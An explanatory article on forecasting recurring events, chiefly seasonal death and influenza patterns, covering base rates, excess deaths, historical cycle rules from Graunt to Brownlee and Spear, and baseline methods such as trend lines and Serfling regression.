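# Forecasting from recurring past events: seasonal patterns, probabilities and outlier years

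## What a recurring pattern can tell a forecaster

Many events recur on a rough schedule. Atlantic hurricanes come mostly in late summer and autumn, hay fever comes in spring, and hospitals in cold countries fill up in winter. Forecasting from recurring events means using records of past occurrences to estimate what the next one will be like. Hospital managers, vaccine makers and life insurers rely on such forecasts. Deaths are a good example because governments count them carefully and some of the counts go back centuries.

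In temperate countries in the northern hemisphere, such as the United States, deaths rise in winter. A prediction that more people in the United States will die next January than next July is therefore nearly safe. A prediction that exactly 290,000 people will die there next January rests on the same pattern but is almost sure to be wrong.

January will almost certainly have more US deaths than July because the usual gap between them is wide. Xu (2019), in *QuickStats*, reported an average of 8,478 US deaths a day in January 2017 and 7,157 a day in July. Over 31 days the difference is about 41,000 deaths, so either month's total could differ from normal by several thousand and January would still be deadlier. Reversing the order would take a disaster, such as the one in England in 1846. According to the Registrar-General's report for 1847, 101,664 people died in the summer quarter of 1846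 and 89,484 in the winter quarter. The summer was hot, the potato crop failed, and cholera and diarrhoea were epidemic.

Predicting the number of deaths is much harder, partly because the population grows and ages. Live Science's *What's the deadliest month of the year?* gives an average of 251,699 US deaths in January for the years 2010 to 2020. Xu's daily figure for January 2017 works out at about 262,800 deaths for the month, some 11,000 above that average. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 3,094,593 deaths in 2025, or about 8,478 a day. An average day in 2025 had about as many deaths as an average January day eight years earlier, so a forecaster who used the old January average without adjusting it would predict far too few deaths.

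The winter rise in deaths varies from year to year. Scottish statisticians measure it by taking deaths from December to March and subtracting the average for the four-month periods before and after. On that measure, The Herald reported 4,137 additional deaths in the winter of 2022–23 and 1,796 the next winter, and National Records of Scotland's *Flu caused one fifth of additional winter deaths* gave 2,704 for the winter after that. The age of a population changes too slowly to explain these differences, so anyone forecasting the number of deaths has to give a range.

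### The basic terms

The simplest evidence for a forecast is a base rate, which is how often an event, or an outcome of a given size, has occurred in comparable past cases. In England, the winter quarter had more deaths than the summer quarter in nine of the ten years from 1838 to 1847, a base rate of 90%. Few people would apply that figure to the United States today, where cholera no longer kills thousands of people in a hot summer. The problem is the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable to the one ahead.

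Choosing a reference class involves judgement, and reasonable choices can give different answers. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter of teaching notes on forecasting, takes the question of whether Joe Biden, then 288 days into a presidential term, would still be president on 1 November 2024. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, or about 84%. Leaving out the five presidents who had gone before day 288 raises the figure to 92%. Actuarial tables for a 78-year-old suggest about an 85% chance of surviving the term. (Biden was still president on that date, an outcome that fits all three figures and so does little to settle which was best.)

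Being free to choose the reference class can also make a forecast worse. The same notes describe an article on the 2016 US election that put Donald Trump in a class of candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president", which by definition included no winners. The article then raised its estimate from zero to 3% because Trump was polling strongly. The notes recommend either using the simplest class, adjusted only for factors that are objective and obviously important, or averaging over many classes. For January deaths, the hard choice is usually how many years to include. The population in the last five winters is most like today's, but those winters may not include a really bad one.

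Deaths vary through the year, so a forecaster needs more than one average. The expected seasonal curve shows how many deaths or cases to expect in each week or month, based on past years. Excess deaths are observed deaths minus the expected number. For March 2026, National Records of Scotland's *Monthly mortality analysis, Scotland* gives 5,277 registered deaths, 418 fewer than expected, so excess deaths were negative. The expected number also accounts for population growth and ageing. For the last quarter of 2025, National Records of Scotland's *Deaths 5% lower than expected in final quarter of 2025* gives 16,382 deaths, compared with the 17,163 expected after these adjustments.

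Excess deaths are easy to confuse with the additional winter deaths in the Scottish figures above. Additional winter deaths are calculated by comparing winter with the months around it, and the figure is positive in almost any ordinary year. Excess deaths are calculated against the number normally expected for the same winter month, so they are close to zero in an ordinary winter.

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes instead of naming one. For example, with invented figures, a forecaster might give US deaths next January a 50% chance of falling between 280,000 and 300,000, and a 5% chance of exceeding 330,000. The first range is a 50% prediction interval, which should contain the outcome half the time, so a total of 310,000 would not show that the forecast was bad. Judging probabilistic forecasts requires comparing many of them with their outcomes.

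Influenza forecasters usually work by season, which in the northern hemisphere runs from roughly October to May and is named after both years, as in 2025–26. An outlier season is one whose size, timing or victims lie far outside the range of the seasons used to make the forecast. Whether a season counts as an outlier depends on the record as much as on the season. *Mortality of the COVID-19 Outbreak in Sweden* identifies 15 severe outbreaks in 160 years of Swedish deaths, with COVID-19 causing the most excess deaths since the influenza of 1918–19. These outbreaks came about once every eleven years on average, so a forecaster working from a single decade could easily have none in the data, and the next one would look like an outlier.

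### Why winter deaths are harder to predict than tides

A harbour office can print the times and heights of high tide for a date years ahead. The Moon and Sun raise the tides in cycles whose lengths astronomers know very precisely. The largest cycle at most ports lasts about 12 hours and 25 minutes, half the time between one passage of the Moon overhead and the next. The predicted height at time *t* is a sum of such cycles:

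h(t) = h₀ + A₁ cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂ cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

Here h₀ is the average sea level at the port, each ω is the speed of one astronomical cycle, and each A and φ give the size and timing of that cycle's effect at that port. Tide forecasters use historical records too, but they use the port's past tide gauge readings to measure these sizes and timings, which are constants of a mechanism that physicists understand independently of those records. The formula gives a deterministic prediction of one height for each date and time. Wind and air pressure can still push the sea well above or below that height, and forecasters need a weather model to predict their effect.

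A forecaster knows when winter will come but not how many people will die in it. The number of deaths depends on the weather, which viruses are circulating, how many people are immune to them and how people behave, and nobody can predict any of these very precisely months ahead. Knowing just one of them isn't enough. The Registrar-General's report compared two cold winters in the 117 districts, mostly towns, that sent in quarterly returns. The winter quarter of 1845 was colder at Greenwich than that of 1847, but the districts recorded fewer deaths in it, 49,996 compared with 56,105. Local registrars blamed the 1847 deaths on expensive food and typhus as well as the cold.

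### Why influenza comes in winter, and why it changes

Influenza is a large part of why some winters are worse than others. *Acute Respiratory Viral Infections Among Adult Patients in Edirne, Turkey* (2025) lists three proposed explanations for its seasonality: the virus survives and spreads better at some temperatures and humidity levels, people spend more of the cold months indoors and close together, and cold or dry air may weaken the body's defences. *Incorporating meteorological factors into a SARIMA model for predicting pediatric influenza epidemics* (2026) cites animal experiments in which influenza spread most efficiently at 5 °C and least at 30 °C. It also cites evidence that cold suppresses part of the nose's immune response and makes the nose slower to clear viruses.

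It is still unclear how much each explanation contributes. Low absolute humidity, meaning little water vapour in the air whatever its temperature, was a promising candidate for the main cause. But *Evaluating Seasonal Variations in Human Contact Patterns* (2024) notes that some epidemiological studies support the idea and others do not, and concludes that humidity is probably one factor among several. In tropical places such as Singapore, influenza may peak in the warmer months or circulate all year.

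Changes in immunity and behaviour can disrupt a seasonal pattern. In Guangzhou, a subtropical city in southern China, influenza among children almost disappeared from spring 2020 to the end of 2021, then peaked in the summer of 2022. *The role of meteorological factors on influenza incidence among children in Guangzhou* suggests that masks, handwashing and smaller gatherings suppressed the virus during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that after two years with little infection, children had less immunity when restrictions eased. This explanation is plausible, but data from one city cannot separate the effect of lost immunity from that of the return to ordinary social life.

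The influenza virus also changes. It makes frequent errors when it copies its genes, and some errors alter the surface proteins that human antibodies recognise. People immune to last winter's strain may then have weaker protection against this winter's, which gives the altered strain an advantage. Virologists call this gradual change antigenic drift. Much more rarely, two influenza viruses infect the same cell and exchange gene segments, which can produce a virus to which hardly anyone is immune. Strains differ in severity and in which age groups they affect most, so two winters with the same weather can have very different death tolls.

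Recent US figures show the effect. Between 2024 and 2025, deaths from all causes rose by less than 1%, but deaths from influenza and pneumonia rose 17%, from 48,139 to 56,511. In a Reuters report by Santhosh, the CDC's Farida Ahmad attributed many of these deaths to a severe influenza season in January and February 2025.

### Graunt and Farr

The distinction between steady and erratic causes of death goes back to John Graunt, a London tradesman who published *Natural and Political Observations upon the Bills of Mortality* in 1662. The bills were weekly printed lists of burials, compiled by parish clerks from causes of death reported by older women called searchers, who viewed each body. Graunt complained that most readers looked only at whether burials had risen or fallen that week. He put together twenty years of bills, covering 229,250 deaths. According to the text in Graunt and Petty's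 *The Economic Writings of Sir William Petty*, consumption, dropsy, gout and even drowning and suicide kept a constant proportion to all burials, whereas plague, smallpox and measles could kill ten times as many people in some years or months as in others. Graunt was willing to quote odds on a steady cause. Because only about one death in 1,500 was that of a "lunatick", he offered to insure any sane person, at one in a thousand, against dying mad in the Bedlam asylum within seven years, but he made no such offer on plague. His years of great mortality were 1592, 1603, 1625 and 1636, which are 11, 22 and 11 years apart. Those gaps could suggest an 11-year cycle, but the great plague of 1665 came 29 years after 1636 and did not fit it.

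William Farr had far better records to work with, because England began registering deaths nationally in 1837. Farr, who had trained in medicine, ran the statistical department of the General Register Office from 1842 to 1880, according to Epsilon's *William Farr (1807–83)*. In 1840 he showed that deaths in a recent smallpox epidemic had risen and fallen along a roughly bell-shaped curve. Later in the decade his office compared registered deaths with a number calculated from earlier years. For the last quarter of 1847, it averaged deaths in the same quarter of the nine previous years in the 117 districts and corrected for population growth of 1.75% a year. This gave 46,549 deaths, but the registrars had recorded 57,925, an excess of 11,376. Influenza had struck London in late November, and in six weeks 11,339 Londoners died, more than 5,000 above the normal number for the season. Only 1,157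 of these deaths were attributed to influenza in the returns, because doctors had recorded bronchitis, pneumonia or asthma instead. According to the Registrar-General's report, the bills for 1665 had the same fault, with 97,306 burials listed but only 68,596 ascribed to plague. Many influenza deaths are still recorded under other causes, which is a large part of the case for counting excess deaths.

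### What the forecaster assumes

Graunt's insurance offer and the calculation for 1847 both depend on the assumption, which forecasters still make, that the next season will come from the same process as the earlier ones. Under this assumption, whatever mixture of weather, viruses, immunity and behaviour produced the mild and severe winters in the record will keep producing them in about the same proportions, after allowing for known trends such as an ageing population. This is a weaker assumption than expecting next winter to look like last winter or like the average.

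No amount of past data can prove that a pattern will continue. David Hume gave the classic argument in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748): anyone who reasons that the future will resemble the past because it always has is assuming what they are trying to prove. Knowing why deaths rise in winter helps, because a forecaster can then ask whether the causes are still in place, though that knowledge also comes from past observation.

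The assumption that a seasonal pattern will continue can hold for decades and then fail. Graunt judged autumn to be the most unhealthy season in London, so a forecaster in the 1660s would have had good reason to expect the worst months then. By the 1840s, when Farr's office was compiling its quarterly returns, deaths in England were normally highest in winter.

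## Checking how regular the pattern is

London's deadliest season shifted from autumn to winter over generations, but a seasonal pattern can also vary from one year to the next. A forecaster can measure that variation before relying on the pattern. It helps to consider four things separately: whether a peak occurs, when it occurs, how high it is, and how many deaths or cases the whole season brings. For influenza, only the occurrence of a peak is close to dependable.

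### Four quantities and their spread

Every series of weekly figures has a highest week, so a forecast of a peak means little until the forecaster says what would count as no peak. *Timing of influenza seasons* covers 37 seasons of official English figures on how many people consult a family doctor with influenza-like illness, from 1988–89 to 2024–25. It gives a peak week for 36 of them, a base rate of 97%. The exception is 2020–21, when measures against COVID-19 kept influenza very low. In some of the 36, though, consultations never rose above the threshold for unusual activity, so a forecast of an epidemic would have failed more often than a forecast of a peak. A season can also bring few excess deaths, as 2015–16 did in the United States, according to *All‐cause versus cause‐specific excess deaths for estimating influenza‐associated mortality*.

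The timing is much less regular. English peaks came anywhere from week 43, in late October, to week 13, at the end of March. In the United States, February was the most common peak month over the 36 seasons to 2017–18, with 15 peaks, according to the CDC's *The Flu Season*. December had seven, and January and March had six each. A forecaster who predicted February every year would have been right 42% of the time.

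Weekly hospital admissions show the timing of flu peaks more precisely. The CDC's *Peak weekly influenza-associated hospitalization rates, by season* lists the peak week for every US season from 2010–11 to 2024–25 except 2020–21, and the CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) adds week 52 for 2025–26. The earliest of these 15 peaks came in week 48, in 2022–23, and the latest came nearly five months later in the season, in week 16 or 17 of 2021–22. At most eight of the 15 peaks fall within four weeks of any given week. Leaving out those two seasons, which followed the COVID-19 lull, cuts the range to about twelve weeks, but a forecaster who does so needs a reason to think that next season cannot be like them.

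Seasons with similar peaks can also have different totals. In 2024–25, weekly admissions peaked at 13.5 per 100,000 people and the season's total reached 127.1, both the highest since 2010–11, as reported in CIDRAP's *US data highlight severity of 2024-25 flu season*. The 2025–26 peak was almost as high, at 12.8, but that season's total ranked third, behind 2024–25 and 2017–18, according to slides from the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit (2026). The CDC's *2024–2025 Influenza Season Summary* rates 2024–25 as high severity, with an estimated 45,000 deaths, while in late May 2026 the CDC classed 2025–26 as moderate.

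How regular a pattern looks depends on which number the forecaster picks. Daily US deaths were about 18% higher in January 2017 than in July, when there were more than 7,000 a day. Even a bad influenza season changes a total that large by only a modest percentage. The winter rise alone is far less steady. Scotland's additional winter deaths, for example, fell by more than half between 2022–23 and 2023–24. A forecast of total deaths can therefore look accurate even if it is far off on the winter rise, which is most of what a hospital manager wants to know.

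### Which deaths follow the calendar

In *National and regional seasonal dynamics of all-cause and cause-specific mortality*, Parks, Bennett and colleagues (2018) analysed all 85,854,176 US deaths from 1980 to 2016. Death rates in men aged 45 and over and women aged 35 and over peaked in December, January or February and were lowest between June and August. Rates in males aged 5 to 34 peaked in June or July, when fatal injuries were most common. Cancer caused nearly a quarter of all deaths, but cancer deaths followed a consistent yearly cycle only above the age of 55. The national winter peak is therefore largely due to older people dying of heart and lung disease. *Analysis of intra-annual mortality fluctuations by cause of death in Italy, 2004–19* reports a similar pattern, with heart disease accounting for 40% of the winter excess and respiratory disease for 16%.

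Some of these patterns lasted and others faded. Above the age of 45, the percentage gap between the highest and lowest months narrowed by less than eight points between 1980 and 2016, which could be due to chance. Among males aged 5 to 24, it narrowed by more than 25 points as the summer rise in fatal injuries shrank. In children under five, the yearly cycle largely disappeared after the late 1990s, so a forecaster who pooled all 37 years would predict a winter rise in deaths that had mostly ended.

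Climate made surprisingly little difference to the seasonal pattern of deaths. At ages 65 to 74, deaths peaked in February in both the Northeast, where the month averaged −3.8 °C, and the Southeast, where it averaged 9.3 °C. The seasonal gap in older people's deaths was also similar in size across regions. Parks and colleagues contrast this with Europe, where an earlier study found that deaths rose less in winter in the cold Nordic countries than in the warmer south, perhaps because Nordic houses are better insulated and heated.

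Averages over decades can hide large differences between winters. In *Influenza and the Winter Increase in Mortality in the United States, 1959–1999*, Reichert and colleagues (2004) compared individual winters using monthly deaths from four classes of disease. Deaths from heart disease, stroke and diabetes tended to peak when deaths from pneumonia and influenza did. The winter rise in deaths was larger when the influenza subtypes H2N2 or H3N2 dominated than when H1N1 or influenza B did. They concluded that influenza was probably the main cause of the winter rise, with weather affecting its timing and size.

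Influenza and deaths both peak in winter, so their weekly figures would rise and fall together even if influenza killed nobody. In *Mortality due to Influenza in the United States*, Dushoff, Plotkin and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by using one figure per season, the number of deaths from November to April above the average level of the other six months. They found that this figure was higher in seasons when more laboratory samples tested positive for influenza, and they attributed an average of 41,400 deaths a year to influenza between 1979 and 2001, about 70% of them to H3N2. The 95% confidence interval for that average is 27,100 to 55,700, and estimates for single seasons are even less reliable.

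Dushoff and colleagues found no consistent link between how cold a winter was and how many people died in it, either around New York or in Illinois and Indiana. This result is weak. For New York, they estimated that cold caused 1,640 pneumonia and influenza deaths a year, with an interval from −1,815 to 5,097, so cold could matter a great deal or not at all. The evidence on H3N2 is firmer, but it is hard to use in forecasts made months ahead because the time of year doesn't indicate which subtype will dominate next winter.

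### Separating a cycle from chance

Before testing for a cycle, a forecaster has to remove differences that have nothing to do with it. February has 28 days in most years and January has 31, so February would have about 10% fewer deaths than January even if people died at a constant rate. Populations also grow, which tends to raise the number of deaths over time. Dushoff and colleagues rescaled every month to 30.44 days, fitted a smooth curve to the long-term change in deaths, and divided each month's deaths by the value of the curve. A month with a value of 1.08 had 8% more deaths than the trend. Without that division, a steady rise in deaths makes nearby years resemble each other even if there is no cycle.

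The usual test is autocorrelation, which compares a series with a copy of itself shifted by a number of months, *k*:

r(k) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₋ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the detrended figure for month *t* and x̄ is the average of the series. If deaths follow a yearly cycle, r is high at shifts of 12, 24 and 36 months and negative at 6 and 18, where winters line up with summers. In a series of *n* random figures, r at any one shift has a 95% chance of falling between about −2/√n and +2/√n. For forty years of monthly figures those limits are ±0.09, so a real winter rise is easy to detect.

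A high r(12) is good evidence that deaths rise every winter, but the rises may still differ greatly in size and timing. To check size or timing, the forecaster can take one number from each season, such as the peak week, and correlate it with the next season's number. For the US peak weeks from 2010–11 to 2019–20, this correlation is about −0.07. A late season was no sign that the next would be early or late, although nine pairs are too few to rule out a moderate link.

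The risk of mistaking chance for a cycle is greatest when nobody knows the cycle's length in advance. A periodogram fits waves of many lengths to a series and measures how much of the variation each one accounts for. One wave will always fit best, even in random numbers. If a researcher tries 50 lengths, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one will pass is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Any cycle found this way needs testing on years that were not used in the search. Parks and colleagues used wavelets, which measure a cycle's strength in successive stretches of the record, so they could see the cycle in young children fade.

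### The 33-week influenza cycle

The physician and statistician John Brownlee applied a periodogram to influenza in London and in 1919 proposed that epidemics came about 33 weeks apart. Influenza seldom broke out between the end of June and the beginning of December, so he added that an epidemic due in those months would not appear and the next would come 66 weeks after the last. The medical officer's annual report quotes him as saying of the timing that "a month either way is of no moment" (London County Council, 1924).

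With these allowances, the cycle is hard to distinguish from a yearly one. Gaps of 33 and 66 weeks add to 99, five weeks short of two years. Brownlee also took the typical examples from London between 1889 and 1896, when the rule worked, and knew that the rule did not describe the city's later epidemics. The epidemiologist Greenwood (1929), in *The Periodicity of Influenza*, could not see why those years should count as typical.

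The Spectator (1925) credited Brownlee with using the cycle to forecast outbreaks in early 1920 and January 1925. Nearly all of London's epidemics peaked in the first five months of the year, however, so a forecast of one in winter was not very likely to fail. The 1925 forecast also fits the article's 66-week interval only if the count starts in the first weeks of an outbreak that lasted from October 1923 to January 1924. On Greenwood's figures, London's influenza deaths peaked in week 7 of 1924 and week 6 of 1925, 52 weeks apart.

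Over a longer record, Brownlee's rule did badly. Greenwood reprinted the council's score for 33 forecasts, of which eight came within four weeks of the actual peak. Chance would give ten or eleven, since two weeks picked at random from a 26-week season are that close about 32% of the time. The rule also failed in the pandemic of 1918–19. The waves of summer 1918 and March 1919 came about 33 weeks apart, consistent with the cycle, but the great epidemic of October and November fell between them, in months when Brownlee expected none.

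B. E. Spear, who worked in the council's public health department, had a rival rule. London's influenza deaths were lowest around week 35, and Spear thought that successive epidemics peaked equally far before and after that point. If an epidemic peaked in week *w*, the next peak should come 2 × (34.5 − w) weeks later. After a peak in week 3, the next should come 63 weeks later, in week 14 of the following year.

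The London County Council (1925) published Spear's claim that this method would have forecast all but three of London's 39 outbreaks since 1889. But Spear counted some very poor forecasts as successes. The error was four weeks or less in only 21 cases, and one forecast in the Council's table was 14 weeks out. Spear also tested the method on the same 36 years of deaths used to find the balance point.

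Even so, Spear's rule was right in 20 of the 33 cases and Brownlee's in only eight, and Greenwood set out to explain why. Suppose that influenza peaks around the same week every year, with some random variation. After a late peak, the wait for the next one will usually be short because the next is due at its normal time. The correlation between the week of a peak and the wait that follows would therefore be about −0.71 even if successive years were independent. In London it was −0.9, and the correlation between the weeks of successive peaks was −0.51. Late peaks did tend to be followed by early ones, but Spear's rule is right only if the correlation between successive peaks is −1. The rule also gives absurd results near its balance point. After an epidemic in week 34, it predicts the next in one week, but after an epidemic in week 35, it predicts the next in 103 weeks.

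Greenwood tested Spear's rule against a simple baseline forecast that named week 8, the London average, every year. Outside the pandemic years, Spear's rule came within four weeks of 22 of the 36 London peaks, and the baseline came that close to 20. In Manchester, Birmingham and Liverpool in the 1920s, the baseline did better. It came within four weeks of nine of the 17 peaks, compared with six for Spear's rule, and its average error was 3.5 weeks, compared with 5.6. A compromise based on the actual London correlation came within four weeks most often, for 25 peaks in London and ten in the other three cities, but its average error in those cities was 4.8 weeks, larger than the baseline's. Any link between successive London epidemics therefore helped little in forecasting elsewhere.

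Forecasts for years after Spear devised the rule are a fairer test, because Spear could not have fitted the rule to them. The first two went well. Spear named week 11 for 1926, and the peak came in week 14. The council then expected an outbreak around the end of that year, and in mid-January 1927 the United Press Association's *Influenza in Europe* reported 137 influenza deaths in a week in the County of London. Greenwood's table shows that the next two peaks were much further from the weeks the rule gave. Spear's note put the usual time of most influenza deaths at week 9 or 10, so anyone who read it could have named week 9 every year without using the rule.

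| Year | Actual peak week | Week given by Spear's rule | Error of Spear's rule (weeks) | Error of naming week 9 (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 14 | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| 1927 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 1928 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| 1929 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 1 |

The average error is 6 weeks for Spear's rule and just under 5 for week 9. Four forecasts are weak evidence, but they give no reason to prefer Spear's more elaborate rule. Someone who stopped checking after 1927 would have thought it a success. The council's medical officer had already judged that influenza normally returned yearly, with shorter gaps near pandemics. That account fits London's history better than a strict 33-week cycle, partly because it allows gaps of different lengths, which also makes it harder to disprove.

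### Whether some seasons are harder to forecast

Even when a winter peak is nearly certain, the course of one season may be harder to predict than that of another. White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, tried to measure this from the figures alone, without using any forecasting method. Their score depends on how widely a series' variation is spread over waves of different frequencies:

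Ω = 1 − H / log(2π), where H = −∫ f(ω) log f(ω) dω

Here f(ω) is the density of the variation at frequency ω, scaled so that it adds up to 1, and the integral runs from −π to π. The variation in random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so H equals log(2π) and the score is zero. A single perfect wave scores 100%. Returns on the S&P 500 share index may score about 1%, and average temperatures, which have a strong yearly cycle, may score more than 50%.

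White and León scored each season of influenza hospital admissions in California from the early 2000s to 2021–22, leaving out 2020–21. The scores ranged from 19.5% in 2021–22 to 41.6% in 2017–18, the season with the highest peak and the most admissions. Peak size accounted for about 81% of the variation in the scores. A large season is therefore not always hard to forecast. One plausible reason is that a large epidemic tends to rise and fall in a single clear curve, while chance clusters of cases make the figures for a small one jagged.

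Forecasters can't calculate the score until the season is over, and it reflects only the shape of the curve, so doubling every weekly figure would leave it unchanged. A forecaster in October 2017 could not have used it to predict the record season that followed. The score also rises when analysts smooth the data more heavily, and it tends to be lower in places with small populations, where it levels off at about 10%.

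Some evidence links the score to real forecasting errors. White and León compared it with archived forecasts of COVID-19 and influenza admissions for US states and the whole country in 2022–23 and 2023–24. For forecasts that combined many teams' predictions, each extra percentage point on the score was associated with an average relative error about 0.5 to 0.9% smaller, though the association for influenza in 2022–23 could have been due to chance. They compared places within the same season, so the results are only indirect evidence about which seasons are easy or hard to forecast. Earlier work also found that forecasts are least accurate when cases are changing fast, as happens on the way up to a high peak.

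Four seasons in California did not fit the general pattern. The 2003–04 and 2005–06 seasons were more forecastable than their peaks would suggest. In 2008–09 and 2009–10, before and after a new H1N1 virus arrived, admissions were less forecastable than the size of the epidemics would suggest. A forecaster who had learned from ordinary winters to expect big seasons to follow a smooth curve would have made the largest errors during the pandemic.

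## Estimating the expected number of deaths from past seasons

The winter peak in deaths varies in timing and size, but a forecaster still needs an expected number of deaths for each week or month. Statisticians who calculate excess deaths call this number the baseline. If the baseline is 5,000 deaths too low, the estimate of excess deaths will be 5,000 too high.

### From last year's figure to a trend line

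The simplest method is to use last year's figure for the same week. It reflects the population almost as it is now, but it also includes anything unusual about last year. If influenza peaked in the second week of January last year, the forecast will have a peak in that week too. Averaging the same week over several years smooths out such irregularities. But a five-year average is centred on the middle year, three years before the forecast year, and deaths may have risen or fallen since then.

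A trend line allows for that change. The forecaster fits a straight line to the five figures by least squares and extends it by a year. With the figures in order from y₁ to y₅, the calculation is short:

forecast = ȳ + 3b, where b = (−2y₁ − y₂ + y₄ + 2y₅) / 10

Here ȳ is the five-year average and b is the yearly increase. The table below applies all three methods to invented figures for one week in January. Deaths start at 10,000 and grow by 100 a year, so the right forecast for the sixth year is 10,500. In the last two columns, severe influenza adds 1,000 deaths to the first or the fifth year.

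| Method | No bad year | Bad first year | Bad fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's figure | 10,400 | 10,400 | 11,400 |
| Five-year average | 10,200 | 10,400 | 10,400 |
| Five-year trend | 10,500 | 10,100 | 11,300 |

The bad year raises the average by 200 wherever it falls, but its effect on the trend forecast depends on its position. A bad first year flattens the line and lowers the forecast by 400, while a bad fifth year steepens the line and raises the forecast by 800. A trend line is right when deaths grow steadily, but it is very sensitive to the first and last years.

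Whether a trend improves the estimate depends on how fast deaths are growing compared with how much they vary by chance. Suppose deaths grow by *g* a year, with independent random variation each year that has a standard deviation of *s*. The average squared error is then g² + 2s² for last year's figure, 9g² + 1.2s² for the five-year average and 2.1s² for the five-year trend. The average is the most accurate if *g* is less than about 0.32*s*, and the trend is the most accurate if *g* is greater. Last year's figure is never the most accurate, although it would do better in a country where deaths moved to a new level and stayed there.

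Estimates of expected deaths can be too low when they leave out a trend, as British figures show. Until February 2024 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) used a simple five-year average of registered deaths as the expected number. By that measure, the UK had excess deaths in every year from 2012 to 2019, and a net excess of about 120,000 over the nine years from 2011 to 2019. With eight consecutive years of excess, the expected numbers were probably too low. The population was growing and ageing, and the number of people aged 70 or over rose by 35% between 2006 and 2023. The ONS's current method allows for these changes and for the trend in death rates, and it gives a net excess of about 26,000 for the same nine years. The average yearly gap between observed and expected deaths, whether above or below, is about 12,500 with the new method and 17,200 with the old one. This comparison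 somewhat favours the new method, because its designers already knew how many people had died in those years.

An average of past years can also be too high. As Britain's population has aged, the number of deaths has tended to rise, but the death rate at a given age has tended to fall. Actuarial Post (2026) reported that mortality in England and Wales in 2025 was almost 7% below the average for 2015–2024. Using that average as a forecast would have overestimated deaths, partly because the ten years include the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic.

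Extending a trend can hide a gradual decline in a population's health from officials, as ONS (2024) explained in a paper for a panel that reviews its methods. If health gets slightly worse every year, the trend line will predict the next worsening, and excess deaths will be close to zero. Officials could instead carry forward the level at the end of the fitted line, so that excess deaths show how mortality has changed since the previous year. For a forecaster, extending the trend is usually better, because the aim is to predict the number of deaths whether or not that number is acceptable.

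### Serfling's regression

An average for each week of the year rests on only a handful of figures, so a curve drawn through 52 such averages is jagged. In 1963 Robert Serfling of the CDC published a smoother method. According to the documentation for flumodelr, a software package for estimating influenza deaths, Serfling's aim was a "standard curve of expected seasonal mortality". For weekly figures, the curve is:

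Y(t) = a + bt + c sin(2πt/52) + d cos(2πt/52)

Y(t) is the expected number of deaths in week *t*, with weeks counted from a chosen starting date. Serfling used four-week periods, so his original equation has 13 in place of 52.

The intercept, *a*, is the level of deaths at the starting date before any seasonal adjustment. The trend, *b*, is the number of deaths added each week by slow changes such as population growth, and it can be negative. The sine and cosine terms produce the seasonal rise and fall. Both complete one cycle a year, but the cosine peaks at the start of the year and the sine peaks a quarter of a year later, around week 13. Their sum is a single wave that can peak in any week, depending on their proportions. The wave rises √(c² + d²) deaths above the trend at its peak and falls equally far below it in the trough. Using two terms instead of an equivalent single cosine with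 an adjustable peak week lets a forecaster find both the height and the timing with ordinary linear regression.

A German example shows the size of each term. Ferenci (2023), in *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations*, fitted a similar curve to German deaths from 2000 to 2019. His version used logarithms and a curved trend. Around 2019 it is close to this one, with *t* counted in weeks from the start of that year:

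Y(t) = 17,440 + 4.3t + 700 sin(2πt/52) + 1,000 cos(2πt/52)

In week 5 the trend adds about 20 deaths to the intercept, the sine term 400 and the cosine term 820, for a total of 18,680. Half a year later, in week 31, the trend adds 130, but the seasonal terms subtract the same 400 and 820, which leaves 16,350. The seasonal wave peaks in week 5, at the beginning of February, about 1,220 deaths above the trend line.

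A single wave is symmetrical, with a trough as broad as its peak. Many later researchers have added a second sine and cosine pair that completes two cycles a year, which allows a sharper winter peak. For annual totals, the shape matters less than the trend. Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, compared four methods in 26 countries. They found that a version of Serfling's regression gave estimates of excess mortality for 2020 similar to those from two methods that combined weekly figures with a trend, and that the plain average differed most from the others.

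### A winter without influenza

Serfling wanted a curve for detecting epidemics, and leaving past epidemics in the data would have raised it. Muscatello, Morton and colleagues (2008), in *Prospective surveillance of excess mortality due to influenza in New South Wales*, explain that Serfling therefore removed the epidemic periods by hand before fitting the curve. The fitted curve estimates deaths in a winter with hardly any influenza. It still rises in winter, because deaths from other causes do, but it is lower than the number of deaths in an ordinary winter.

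*The impact of influenza epidemics on mortality* (1997) applied a regression of this kind to US deaths from 1972 to 1992. Deaths from all causes exceeded the curve by an average of 21,300 per influenza season, with a range from zero to 47,200. A forecast of total winter deaths based on the curve alone would therefore have been too low by about 21,300 on average.

The German curve above has the same limitation, because Ferenci treated winter epidemics separately. In his simulations, each winter had a 45% chance of an extra peak, which raised deaths by 12% to 39% at its height. If such a peak came in week 5 of 2019, deaths that week would be about 20,800 to 26,000, compared with 18,680 on the curve. To forecast an ordinary winter, one can fit the curve to all the normal seasons, including their epidemics, or keep Serfling's version and add the average number of epidemic deaths.

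Estimates of excess deaths also depend on the kind of baseline. The ONS fits its model to ordinary winters with their influenza deaths included, so an average influenza season produces little or no excess. The same season could have thousands of excess deaths when measured against Serfling's curve. Both figures may be correct, but they aren't directly comparable.

To remove epidemics from the data, analysts must decide which weeks count as epidemic. One option is to fit the curve to a single quiet season. The flumodelr documentation does this with the US season of 2011–12 and extends the result to 2012–13. With so little data, the regression may attribute part of the seasonal fall in deaths to a long-term decline and carry it into the next year, because a straight line and a sine wave have a correlation of −0.78 over a single year.

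Another option is to fit the curve only to summer months, when influenza is rare, and use its seasonal waves to estimate expected deaths in winter. *Determinants of Influenza Mortality Trends*, which covers US deaths from 1959 to 2016, reports that the height of the curve depends on which months count as summer. June to September gave the best fit. The winter level is extrapolated from summer data, and this type of model can even produce a negative number of influenza deaths.

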